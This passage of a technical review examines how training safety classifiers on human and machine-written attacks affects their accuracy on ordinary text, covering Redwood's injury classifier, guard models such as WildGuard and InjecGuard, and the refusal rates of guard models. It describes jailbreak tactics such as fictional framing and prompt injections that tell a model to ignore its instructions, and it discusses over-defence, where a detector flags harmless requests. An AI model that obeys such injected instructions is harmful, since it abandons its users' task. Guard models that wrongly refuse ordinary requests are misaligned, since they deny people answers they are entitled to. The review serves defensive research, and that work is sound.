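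Replacing about 17% of the ordinary data with attacks did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary data, and it raised accuracy on first-round attacks from 48.0% to 73.3%. This may depend on having so much ordinary data that losing a sixth of it hardly matters. In the question-answering experiment, cutting the original data from 23,100 questions to 11,300, without adding any attacks, lowered F1 by 6.3 points for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa. Developers with only a few thousand ordinary texts should therefore add attacks without removing any of those texts.

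In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the outcome also depended on the model. With BERT, adding all three rounds lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 90.9% on SNLI and from 86.7% to 85.6% on MNLI. These losses are small, but they are in the direction theory predicts for a model less able to fit both sources.

Most of the attack data in this project came from failed attacks. Workers kept trying to fool the model until they succeeded or ran out of attempts, and the researchers put the failures in the training set too. The model had answered more than 80% of the collected examples correctly, which implies that only about 25,000 of the roughly 1.1 million examples in the combined training set were successful attacks. The finding that attack data did no harm therefore applies to a mixture with many failed attempts and very few successes. The question-answering results suggest that this kind of mixture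 is safer.

Training on attack data alone lowered scores by 9 points on SNLI and 4.5 on MNLI. The larger drop on SNLI is to be expected, since SNLI resembles the attack data less than MNLI does. Its passages are very short image captions, while the attackers worked with passages of several sentences.

### Why short and long collection efforts disagree

Kaushik and colleagues collected attacks on models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues suspected that attack data might need many rounds of collection to help. They ran 20 rounds, using ten paragraphs from out-of-copyright books. One group of workers had no model to fool, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. For the main test, NLI researchers wrote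 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs without a model.

For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model gave the highest accuracy. After that, adding more of them helped little, while adding attack data kept improving the model. By round 20, training on attacks against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy. This was 26% fewer errors than training on the sentences written without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for those sentences. Training on attacks against the fixed model gave an accuracy between the two. The updated-model data gave the best result even though it had about 10% fewer examples after other workers checked the labels.

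The reason is probably that the updated-model data is more varied, because retraining the model after every round stops workers from relying on old tricks. After cutting the datasets to equal size, Wallace and colleagues counted 25,600 distinct word pairs in the updated-model data and 23,300 in the data written without a model. Labels in the updated-model data were also harder to guess from superficial cues. A classifier that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, got 69.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% in the data written without a model.

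A small batch of attacks covers a few weaknesses and leaves out most ordinary cases, whereas a large and varied one can cover much of the task. This explains some of the disagreement between the two experiments, but the choice of tests explains more. Wallace and colleagues found that twenty rounds of attacks improved the model on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. All three of their final models performed about as well as the starting model on MNLI and on HANS, a test of whether models rely too much on shared words.

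Results for safety classifiers are more likely to resemble those from the early rounds. By the end, the inference model had about 700 training examples for every paragraph it would be used on, and no safety project has nearly that many for every subject people write about. Most safety projects have also stopped after three or four rounds. An attack example cost about twice as much to collect as one written without a model, so a team with a small budget that mainly wants better performance on ordinary data should spend it on labelling ordinary data. Attack examples are worth the money if the classifier has to resist attacks.

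### Repeating the same examples

Developers can give attack examples more influence by copying them in the training data, without collecting more. Including an example k times has roughly the same effect as multiplying its loss by k. Vidgen and colleagues copied their first-round entries five times and entries from another round a hundred times.

Copying each round's roughly 8,000 training entries a hundred times produces about 800,000 entries, compared with about 469,000 texts from the initial public datasets. Most of the training loss then comes from a few thousand distinct entries by about 20 annotators. The copies add no new information, so the model is more likely to learn the quirks of those entries, and the mixture bound described earlier becomes looser as the weighting grows more uneven. Even the fivefold copy lowered performance on the third-round test set.

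Redwood, in contrast, found that oversampling attack examples by a factor of three to five had almost no effect on its injury classifier. When a large model already fits its training texts, its loss on them is small, so repeating them adds little. If the average loss on an attack example has fallen to 0.01, five copies contribute only 0.05, which may be less than the loss on one difficult ordinary snippet.

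The safest way to choose the number of copies is to try several and compare the results on two validation sets, one of new attacks and one of ordinary texts. Using only the attacks would favour heavy copying whenever it improves results on them, even if it worsens results on ordinary texts.

### Forgetting ordinary data

Training an existing classifier further on only the new attack examples is quicker than retraining it on all the data. But the loss then includes only the attacks, so nothing stops the weights from moving away from values that worked well on ordinary texts. Researchers call the resulting decline in performance on those texts catastrophic forgetting.

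Two experiments with BERT show how much this can matter. Nie and colleagues mixed their first round of attacks, 16,946 training examples, with the ordinary data. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues took a BERT model already trained on the same ordinary data and trained it further on only those attacks.

| Training | First-round attacks | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
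| Nie: ordinary data | 0% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Nie: ordinary data mixed with attacks | 44.2% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| Sinha: ordinary data | 21% | 90% | 86% |
| Sinha: ordinary data, then attacks only | 44% | 82% | 77% |

Both methods reached the same accuracy on attacks. Mixing cost nothing on SNLI and 0.4 points on MNLI, while training on the attacks afterwards cost 8 and 9 points. The two teams trained their models separately and may have used different settings, but those are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Leaving out the ordinary data did most of the damage, and it gained nothing in return. (Nie's starting model scores 0% because the test set contains only examples that had fooled it.)

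Continuing to train a model on new data alone doesn't always make it forget. Wallace and colleagues also did this, and their models kept their accuracy on MNLI. They used RoBERTa, which is stronger than BERT, and about 7,000 examples, less than half as many as Sinha and colleagues used. They also merged two of the three labels, so confusing those two no longer counted as a mistake.

The usual remedy is replay, or including some of the old data in every update. The most thorough version mixes in all the ordinary data. A version that needs less compute draws a new random sample of ordinary texts for each update, so that the loss always includes some ordinary data. These experiments don't show how small the sample can be.

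Developers can also average the weights of the old classifier and the retrained one:

w_avg = (1 − λ)·w_old + λ·w_new

Setting λ = 0 keeps the old classifier, and λ = 1 keeps the new one. Developers can test several values in between on ordinary texts and attacks without further training. For a single linear layer on fixed features, averaging the weights and biases also averages the log-odds. If the old classifier gives a harmless text log-odds of −2 (a score of 0.12) and the new one gives it +1 (0.73), the halfway classifier gives it −0.5 (0.38). At a threshold of 0.5, the new classifier wrongly flags the text and the halfway classifier does not. For the same reason, the halfway classifier may miss an attack that the new one only just catches.

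A deep network has no such guarantee, since its output isn't a simple sum of its weights. Averaging is most likely to work if the new model was trained starting from the old one and its weights haven't changed much. None of these inference experiments tried averaging, so developers would have to test the averaged model as carefully as any other.

### Multiplying human attacks by machine

Human-written attacks are expensive, so Sinha and colleagues trained a language model, T5, to imitate them. In their simpler method, they trained T5 to produce the human attacker's sentence from a passage and the intended label. Their other method adds a small classifier that steers T5 towards the intended label as it generates each word. This method mostly recombined phrases from existing attacks.

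Sinha and colleagues tried both methods on the hate speech data from Vidgen and colleagues, giving T5 the first half of an entry to complete. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. On test entries from the round they imitated, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 with plain imitation and 0.83 with steering. On the next two rounds, plain imitation lowered it by 0.01 and steering raised it by 0.02, a difference of about one standard error. The imitations therefore helped mainly against attacks like the ones T5 had copied. All these test rounds came from the attack project, and Sinha and colleagues report no hate speech results on ordinary posts.

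The researchers did measure performance on ordinary data for natural language inference, and it got worse. After training on the human attacks, BERT's accuracy was 82% on SNLI and 77% on MNLI. Further training on plain imitations lowered these to 74% and 69%, and steered imitations lowered them to 75% and 66%. Accuracy on first-round attacks rose from 44% to 48% with plain imitations and 51% with steered ones. The researchers checked 100 examples from each method and found correct labels on only 39% of the plain imitations and 78% of the steered ones. The losses on ordinary data were similar despite this gap, so wrong labels may not be the main cause. Another stage of training without ordinary data could alone have caused much of the decline.

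Adding more imitations didn't always improve accuracy, even on attacks. Training on the human attacks without imitations gave 44.1% accuracy on first-round attacks. Accuracy was 36.5% with 1,000 plain imitations added, 48.2% with 850,000, and 43.9% with 1.6 million.

The worst result came from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. BERT's accuracy fell to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI after it was trained on TextFooler's altered versions of the human attacks. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop. Only about half of the altered examples still had the right label.

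Training on texts with words replaced by synonyms doesn't have to lower accuracy this much. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses a similar program, A2T, which changes at most 10% of the words in a text. Before each pass through the training data, A2T alters a chosen share of the texts, and the model learns from the originals and the altered copies, with equal weight on the two losses. BERT's accuracy on unaltered text rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on film reviews and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI, the benchmark where its accuracy collapsed after training on TextFooler's examples.

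A variant of A2T uses another language model to suggest replacement words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, which makes the original label wrong. With this variant, accuracy fell to 93.1% on film reviews and 87.9% on SNLI. The share of altered texts mattered less. When the researchers varied it for film reviews, robustness and ordinary accuracy were not very sensitive to the change, and a higher share didn't always make the model more robust. These altered texts are machine edits of ordinary texts and stay much closer to ordinary data than human attacks do, so a safety team shouldn't assume that it can choose the share of human attacks as freely.

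## Setting a strict threshold: the injury-classifier experiment

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that training on attacks had not affected their injury classifier's performance on ordinary data. They tested this on 100,033 ordinary snippets, compared with the nearly 16,000 Wikipedia comments that Dinan and colleagues used. They also ran the classifier at a threshold of about 0.2%, where it let almost no injuries through. But with so few misses, a large change in the miss rate could go unnoticed. A follow-up analysis also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks.

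### The task and the four classifiers

The system reads three sentences of a story and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. The broad definition of injury covered anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to a living person or animal, as well as illness, death, and news that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task that a fairly small model could do well, with failures that people could recognize without special training.

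The opening sentences came from a fan fiction archive, and the fourth sentences came from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model that the researchers had trained further on the same archive. By mistake, they had trained it only on files from an early part of the alphabetical list, which included many stories about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler accepted that the ordinary test might therefore cover a narrower range of injuries.

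The classifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, adapted to score the fourth sentence for injury. The researchers trained four versions, adding one kind of attack data at a time and removing the same number of initial snippets.

| Classifier | Attack data added at this step | Total attack snippets | Share of the 166,210 training snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0 | 0% |
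| Manual | 1,492 attacks written without special tools | 1,492 | 0.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 machine paraphrases of those attacks | 14,006 | 8.4% |
| Tool-assisted | 4,904 attacks written with the rewriting tool | 18,910 | 11.4% |

Two thirds of the attack data came from GPT-3, which the researchers used to rewrite each human-written attack with new names and details. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier scored as harmless, and labellers found injuries in just 21% of these. People wrote the other 6,396 attack snippets, which make up 3.8% of the final training set.

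For each of the four mixtures, the researchers trained 25 classifiers, combining five learning rates with five random seeds, and kept the one with the lowest false negative rate. The published results therefore compare only the best of 25 runs for each mixture. If attack data made some training runs much worse on ordinary text, this selection would tend to hide it.

### How story quality set the threshold

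A false alarm does little harm here because the generator can produce another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest threshold that didn't make the stories noticeably worse.

They had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered sentences written for the same opening, with between 4 and 100 pairs per opening. The better sentence earned one point and the other none, or each earned half a point if the contractor saw no difference. To estimate story quality at a threshold t, the researchers kept only the sentences that scored below t and calculated

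Q(t) = average over openings of (points earned by the accepted sentences)/(number of accepted sentences)

If a classifier accepts three sentences for an opening, and one won its comparison, one tied and one lost, that opening contributes (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 50%. An opening with no accepted sentences contributes 0. A value of 50% means that filtering does not reduce quality. Any classifier's scores can be applied to the same comparisons, so the researchers could try many thresholds without collecting new judgements.

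For each classifier, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% interval for Q stayed above 48%. These thresholds ranged from 0.174% to 0.208%. To check them, the researchers used 5,000 openings and gave the generator up to 100 tries on each to produce a sentence that the classifier accepted. Contractors compared the accepted sentence with an unfiltered one, and the accepted sentences earned between 49.2% and 49.6% of the points.

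A threshold this low is practical because a story can continue in many directions. Ziegler said in the interview that he would expect quality to fall more on tasks that leave less freedom. Most chatbots would be unusable if a guard model flagged a quarter of harmless messages, as these classifiers do with harmless snippets.

The method also makes the four false positive rates more alike. Each classifier got a threshold at which its filter did about the same small amount of damage to the stories, so a classifier with many more false positives would have needed a higher threshold. An appendix describes a second rule with a similar effect, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and unfiltered generator to 0.5. If a classifier accepts a share p of the sentences for an opening, filtering multiplies the probability of each accepted sentence by 1/p, so the divergence for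 that opening is ln(1/p). A divergence of 0.5 corresponds to accepting 61% of sentences.

With the amount of filtering roughly fixed, any damage from the attack data should appear mainly as missed injuries.

### Two or three misses

The ordinary test set contained 2,447 injurious snippets and 97,586 harmless ones.

| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed | False positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
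| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% (25.3–25.8%) |
| Manual | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% (26.7–27.3%) |
| Paraphrase | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% (27.5–28.1%) |
| Tool-assisted | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% (24.2–24.8%) |

The tool-assisted classifier caught 2,445 injuries and raised about 23,900 false alarms, so its precision was roughly 9%.

Together, the four classifiers missed only four snippets, and Ziegler and colleagues call just one of these clearly injurious. In it, a character expects not to die forgotten and sighs, "Not like Alex", which reveals that Alex has died. The baseline, manual and paraphrase classifiers missed this snippet, but the tool-assisted classifier caught it. The tool-assisted classifier missed a remark that a man "didn't look so good" when the speaker last saw him, which the baseline caught. The man might have been hurt or drunk. All four classifiers missed a mention of somebody's past life,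 which implies that the person once died.

With so few misses, the result depends on how labellers judged one or two doubtful cases. If they had judged the remark about the man harmless, the tool-assisted classifier would have had one miss and the baseline two, and attack data would have appeared to halve the miss rate.

### How large a change the test could hide

Two misses in 2,447 give a false negative rate of 0.08%. The exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 0.01%, the rate at which two or more misses would have a 2.5% chance, to about 0.30%, the rate at which two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The highest plausible rate is therefore about 30 times the lowest.

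Suppose the baseline's true rate was 0.08% and training on attacks doubled it. The expected number of misses would rise to four, but there would be two or fewer about 24% of the time. If training tripled the rate, there would be two or fewer misses 6% of the time. These figures assume that the baseline's true rate is known, but it is as uncertain as the other classifier's.

An interval for the ratio of the two rates accounts for the uncertainty in both. If the baseline and tool-assisted classifiers had each missed two injuries in separate samples of 2,447, the exact 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1/14 to 14. They were actually tested on the same snippets, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but it helps little here because the classifiers disagreed on only two of the injurious snippets and each caught one of them.

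The test rules out a large absolute loss. Even at the upper limit of 0.30%, the tool-assisted classifier would miss only about seven of the 2,447 injuries. That might be acceptable for a story generator. But Ziegler and colleagues chose this task as a model of situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic, where a fourteenfold increase in failures would matter a great deal.

Their ROC curves, which plot recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, give somewhat better evidence. The researchers drew one for each classifier using 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10%. At the higher thresholds, the classifiers missed many more injuries, so the comparison no longer depended on two or three snippets. The classifiers trained on more attack data did not look noticeably worse, even though attacks had replaced some of their ordinary training snippets. This makes a severe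 loss of ranking ability unlikely, although the researchers don't say how small a difference the curves could show.

### Why the false positive rates are hard to interpret

The baseline and paraphrase classifiers had the same reported threshold, but their false positive rates differed by 2.3 percentage points, or about 2,200 harmless snippets. Sampling error in the test set can't explain a difference that large. The tool-assisted classifier had all of the paraphrase classifier's attack data and more, yet its false positive rate was the lowest of the four, so the difference alone does not show that attack data caused false alarms.

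Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference. The published intervals account for which snippets were in the test set, but not for the random seed or the learning rate, and the paraphrase classifier used a higher learning rate than the other three. If two baseline classifiers with different seeds also tend to differ by two points, the table doesn't show whether attack data had an effect. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 candidates in each condition, so they could have measured this variation, but they report only the chosen classifiers.

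Using the same threshold for the baseline and paraphrase classifiers doesn't make them equally strict. Each classifier had only two misses, which is too few to compare their false alarms at equal recall.

False alarms can also be concentrated on certain kinds of story, which an average false positive rate doesn't show. In the check on 5,000 openings, the researchers list those for which a classifier accepted none of the generator's sentences: 4 for the baseline, 3 for the manual classifier, 9 for the paraphrase classifier and 13 for the tool-assisted one. Most involve violence, illness or death, and some leave little room for a harmless continuation, such as one that ends with a character about to describe what happened after his father was knocked out. Others seem easy to continue safely. For example, the paraphrase classifier rejected every continuation of an opening that ends with a character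 feeling a tug on his fishing line.

If the openings are independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of harm, and the possible harm affects only 0.26% of openings. Still, the result shows how a classifier could flag fewer harmless snippets overall while becoming useless for a few stories.

### Failures under repeated sampling

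A false negative rate measured on random snippets doesn't show how often the whole system outputs a description of an injury. When the classifier rejects a sentence, the generator tries again, which gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. Violent scenes need more attempts, so misses in those scenes matter more.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. The classifier accepts 90% of the sentences generated after an opening about a picnic, and 10% of those generated after an opening about a sword fight. For each opening, one generated sentence in 1,000 is an injury that the classifier misses. The system keeps sampling until the classifier accepts a sentence, so its final sentence is injurious 0.1/90 = 0.11% of the time for the picnic and 0.1/10 = 1% of the time for the sword fight. If users supply the two openings equally often, the failure rate is 0.56%. But pooling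 1,000 random sentences from each opening would give an estimate of only 0.2%, because two of the 1,000 accepted sentences would be injurious.

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted test snippet a weight w(x) = 1/p(x), where p(x) is the share of sentences that the classifier accepts for opening x. They estimated p(x) by generating 100 new sentences for the opening. The estimated failure rate is

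F = (total weight of accepted snippets that are injurious)/(total weight of all accepted snippets)

In the example, the picnic contributes 900 accepted sentences, each weighted 1/0.9, and the sword fight contributes 100, each weighted 10. Both openings then have a total weight of 1,000, as they should when users supply them equally often, and F is the correct 0.56%.

On the real test set, the estimated number of injuries per 100,000 final sentences was 3.0 for the baseline, 4.9 for the manual classifier, 3.4 for the paraphrase classifier and 2.2 for the tool-assisted classifier. The apparent improvement from 3.0 to 2.2 is well within the uncertainty, as the 95% intervals are 0 to 7.0 for the baseline and 0 to 5.6 for the tool-assisted classifier.

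Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers computed them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the openings they already had. If the test set included no missed injury from an especially violent opening, none of the resamples could include one either. Weights could reach 100, so a single such miss could raise the estimate substantially.

This method is cheaper than labelling the final output of each classifier separately, which would have taken about four times as many labels. Ziegler said in the interview that the researchers had already paid for two labels on each of the 100,000 snippets when they realized that the simple calculation was wrong.

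### Twice as long to find an attack

The "no harm" result is more interesting if the attack data changed the classifier substantially. Ziegler and colleagues measured that change by timing contractors as they looked for new attacks at the strict thresholds. Each day for 14 days, they assigned each contractor one of the four classifiers without revealing which. The interface rescaled the scores so that the target always appeared to be 0.05.

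| Method of attack | Baseline | Tool-assisted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The figures without the tool come from a smaller experiment, in which the time rose by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Ziegler and colleagues still report in their conference proceedings abstract that the time without tools tripled.

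The attacks also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and gave lower ratings to attacks on the classifiers trained on more attack data. The most severe attack on the baseline mentioned a character's only remaining hand. The most severe attack on the tool-assisted classifier placed a character in the afterlife with her father, implying that he had died too.

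Attacks written for the tool-assisted classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. If training on attacks had created many new weaknesses, contractors should have found some that the baseline didn't share. This result supports the claim that retraining did little damage, but only for the kinds of text those contractors tried.

### A classifier that had hardly learned its attacks

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, published a much less favourable assessment. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the 1,513 tool-assisted attacks in the validation set harmless, so it flagged at most 15. The paper reports that 67% of these snippets, or about 1,010, were injurious. The classifier therefore caught at most 1.5% of the injurious snippets.

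This is consistent with the longer attack times. Retraining could raise an injurious snippet's score from 0.1% to 1%, which is enough to flag it at the strict threshold but far too low at a threshold of 0.5. Contractors would then have to work harder, even though the classifier would still rate the snippet as almost certainly harmless.

The way the researchers collected the training attacks may have contributed. Contractors could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, but the final thresholds were more than 20 times lower. A snippet that scored 3% counted as a successful attack during collection, yet the classifier would have caught it at the strict threshold without any retraining. Some of the training attacks therefore relied on mistakes the deployed system wouldn't have made.

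dmz attributes the poor fit to small models that couldn't learn much from about 6,000 attacks. The training settings may also have played a part, since each classifier made only one pass through its data at a low learning rate. Repeating the attack examples made almost no difference, however, so more exposure alone was probably not enough.

The absence of harm is much less informative because the classifier fit the attack data poorly. Attack data can damage ordinary performance only by changing how the classifier scores ordinary text. A classifier that learned little from the attacks should score ordinary text much as it did before, even if learning them properly would have caused damage. The experiment supports the narrower claim that small changes in scores doubled the attack time without greatly reducing ordinary performance. A developer whose classifier learns to score most attacks above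 0.5 can't assume that ordinary performance will be as well preserved.

dmz also suspects that the classifier learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, as described earlier. A modest response to style would fit both findings. If an odd phrase typical of the rewriting tool multiplied the odds of injury by 15, a score of 0.1% would become 1.5%, which is above the strict threshold and far below 0.5. Ordinary stories, which rarely contain such phrases, would keep their scores.

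Members of the Redwood team, using other tricks, found blunter attacks than the contractors had. But they don't compare how long it took to find such attacks on the baseline and tool-assisted classifiers, so it is unclear whether the gain in robustness extends to other styles of attack. dmz concludes that the project failed to produce a robust classifier but didn't show that adversarial training can't work, because better choices in training and data collection might have changed the result.

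### Evidence from larger models

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, because many of the classifier's failures came from not understanding the text. A larger model might also fit the attacks, which would make its performance on ordinary data a more useful test of side effects. There appears to be no published repeat of the experiment with a larger model. A reader asked under the follow-up post whether the team planned to try this, but got no answer. dmz had already explained that the team was moving to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because the team could learn faster from them.

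*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reused Redwood's data and the same 304-million-parameter model. The researchers trained on the initial stories and kept the human-written attacks for testing. During training, a program altered either the numbers that represent the input words or the activations in an early layer of the model. Varying the strength of these changes produced classifiers with different balances of ordinary and attack performance. Altering the early layer gave slightly better results where ordinary and attack performance were most evenly balanced. The researchers didn't train any classifier on the human attacks, so the experiment can't show how training on them affects ordinary performance.

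*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on model size. The researchers trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam, rating film reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. A program attacked each classifier by adding a short string of mostly meaningless text to the end of an input. In each round, the researchers added 200 new attacks to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and unaltered data.

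On several tasks, training these classifiers on attacks cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models reached the same level in fewer rounds than smaller ones. Performance on unaltered validation data usually stayed the same or improved. So a classifier can become much harder to fool with one kind of attack without getting worse at its original task, at least when every update includes unaltered examples.

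Human-written attacks are harder to handle than random-looking text at the end of an email. Such text is easy to distinguish from anything in a normal email and doesn't change the correct label, so a model can learn to ignore it without changing how it classifies ordinary sentences. Even for the largest models that Howe and colleagues tested on spam, training against strings at the end of the text didn't reliably protect against strings at the beginning, which suggests the models learned something quite specific. A story that implies a death uses the same words as harmless fiction, so a large model that learned to catch it might also have to change its scores on ordinary stories.

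## Guard models for language models: false alarms on real traffic

When a guard model raises a false alarm, a person doesn't get an answer to a harmless question, whereas a false alarm from the injury classifier only made a story generator try once more. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that handles ten million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 10,000 of them. Companies that run chatbots can count these refusals on real traffic, which most hate speech researchers can't do. But OpenAI and Anthropic report no separate result for training on human-written attacks, and Anthropic changed several parts of its systems at once, so the effect of that training is hard to isolate.

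Two open projects give more detail about their training data but test only on benchmarks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that checks both users' prompts and chatbots' replies. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) is about detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to make a language model abandon its task.

| Project | Human-written attacks in the training data | Machine-made examples | Test of ordinary performance |
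|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier, Markov and colleagues | No figure given; a red team looked for faults | 69,000 synthetic examples, some aimed at known faults | Real traffic |
| WildGuard, Rao and colleagues | At most 9,491 prompts from older safety datasets (11% of items), of which 2,130 are harmful | About 40,400 items with jailbreak prompts (47%), half of them harmful | Benchmarks |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu | An unknown share of 15,666 injections, mostly from public datasets | 435 added injections, then 1,000 harmless look-alikes | Benchmarks |
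| Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues | None listed | All the harmful examples described | Real traffic |
| Their successor, Cunningham and colleagues | Apparently some; no figure given | Most of the data | Real traffic |

The human-written prompts in WildGuard's training data come from datasets that existed before WildGuard, so even they are not attacks on it. Many of their writers were trying to provoke a chatbot.

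### False alarms that a red team found

OpenAI's moderation classifier gives a text separate scores for hate, violence, self-harm and other categories. Before each release, an internal red team (people who attack a system to find its faults) looks for mistakes that don't show up on the test data. Markov and colleagues report that the team found two kinds of false alarm. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. It also flagged harmless sentences about cats because of words such as "black".

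Hard examples had caused a similar problem. The training data included 21 texts containing the phrase "all immigrants", taken from work by Röttger and colleagues, who wrote HateCheck. Seventeen of these texts were labeled harmful, and the classifier sometimes rated the phrase on its own as hateful.

The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" instead of simply adding the red team's discoveries to the training data. They filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. This teaches a classifier that neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

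To compare the effects of different training data, the researchers trained one version on about 90,000 public texts, a second on those texts plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic. They tested each version on production data and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives average precision.

| Category | Public texts | With synthetic examples | With production texts too |
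|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41.7% | 55.1% | 84.3% |
| Hateful threats | 39.3% | 57.0% | 85.1% |
| Violence | 49.0% | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Graphic violence | 16.5% | 9.3% | 44.3% |
| Harassment | 25.8% | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Self-harm | 6.3% | 8.6% | 62.1% |

The synthetic examples improved performance on seven of the eight categories, including two that the table omits, but performance on graphic violence fell by almost half. Both that drop and the gain on hate could be noise. The validation set held about 5,500 texts, and if the researchers drew it at random, only about 14 would contain graphic violence and about nine hate.

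Production texts helped more than synthetic ones in every category except sexual content involving minors. The researchers find useful examples in real traffic, without asking anyone to write attacks, by scoring a large sample with the current classifier and then labeling some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The classifier can then learn from many of its uncertain cases, but texts that it confidently misjudges as harmless will turn up only in the random part.

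Markov and colleagues also tried to stop the classifier from relying on features that differ between public and production texts. They added a second output, called a critic, and trained the classifier to minimize

L_class + λ·D

where L_class is the usual loss, λ is 0.01, and D is the largest gap the critic can create between its average outputs for the two sources. To keep D small, the network has to represent the texts in a way that hides their source. With public and synthetic data, this raised average precision on graphic violence from 9.3% to 50.7%, but lowered it on hate from 55.1% to 47.6%. With labelled production texts included, hate still fell slightly, from 84.3% to 81.8%.

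Developers could use the same method to make attack examples harder to tell from ordinary texts, which should make a classifier less likely to use an attacker's style as a shortcut. The mixed results suggest that the method is most useful for categories with few labelled ordinary examples. For other categories, it may remove features that the classifier needs.

### Jailbreak prompts with harmless counterparts

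A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 extract jailbreak tactics that users had invented in real conversations with chatbots. Their program then wrote the training prompts by rewriting plain requests with two to seven of these tactics, chosen at random.

The program rewrote harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The training data contain about 20,300 items with harmful jailbreak prompts and 20,100 with harmless ones, so an elaborate fictional frame barely helps predict the label. The plain requests also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

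The researchers retrained the model with one source left out at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives F1 for detecting harmful prompts.

| Training data | Average of five public benchmarks | Jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuard's test set | WildGuard's whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| Without synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 84.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
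| Without synthetic plain prompts | 83.6% | 85.7% | 89.8% |
| Without real users' prompts | 83.9% | 84.6% | 88.7% |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 84.8% | 84.5% | 86.8% |

Including the jailbreak-style prompts raised average F1 on the public benchmarks by 1.5 points, whereas one-sided attacks lowered performance in the offensive-message project. The balance between harmful and harmless jailbreaks may be one reason for the difference. But these prompts make up nearly half of the training data, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. Average F1 also isn't a good measure of false alarms, because two of the five benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

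ToxicChat, another of the five, is closer to ordinary data because its prompts come from real users. WildGuard's training data included 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the total, and leaving them out lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. So even a small sample of real traffic is worth keeping when a developer adds tens of thousands of attacks. OpenAI's moderation service labeled those 1,888 prompts, so WildGuard may also have learned some of the service's mistakes.

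Rao and colleagues also placed WildGuard in front of a chatbot that had no safety training. The success rate of harmful jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts rose from 0% to 0.4%. With another guard model, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, the chatbot refused 16% of the harmless prompts.

However, there were only 250 harmless prompts, so 0.4% is a single refusal, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 2.2%. A test this small can detect a guard model that refuses one harmless request in six, but it cannot distinguish a refusal rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company with millions of users.

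### Detectors that react to "ignore"

Many prompt injections tell a language model to ignore its earlier instructions. A detector trained on these attacks may treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack wherever it appears. One widely used detector, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu call this problem over-defence.

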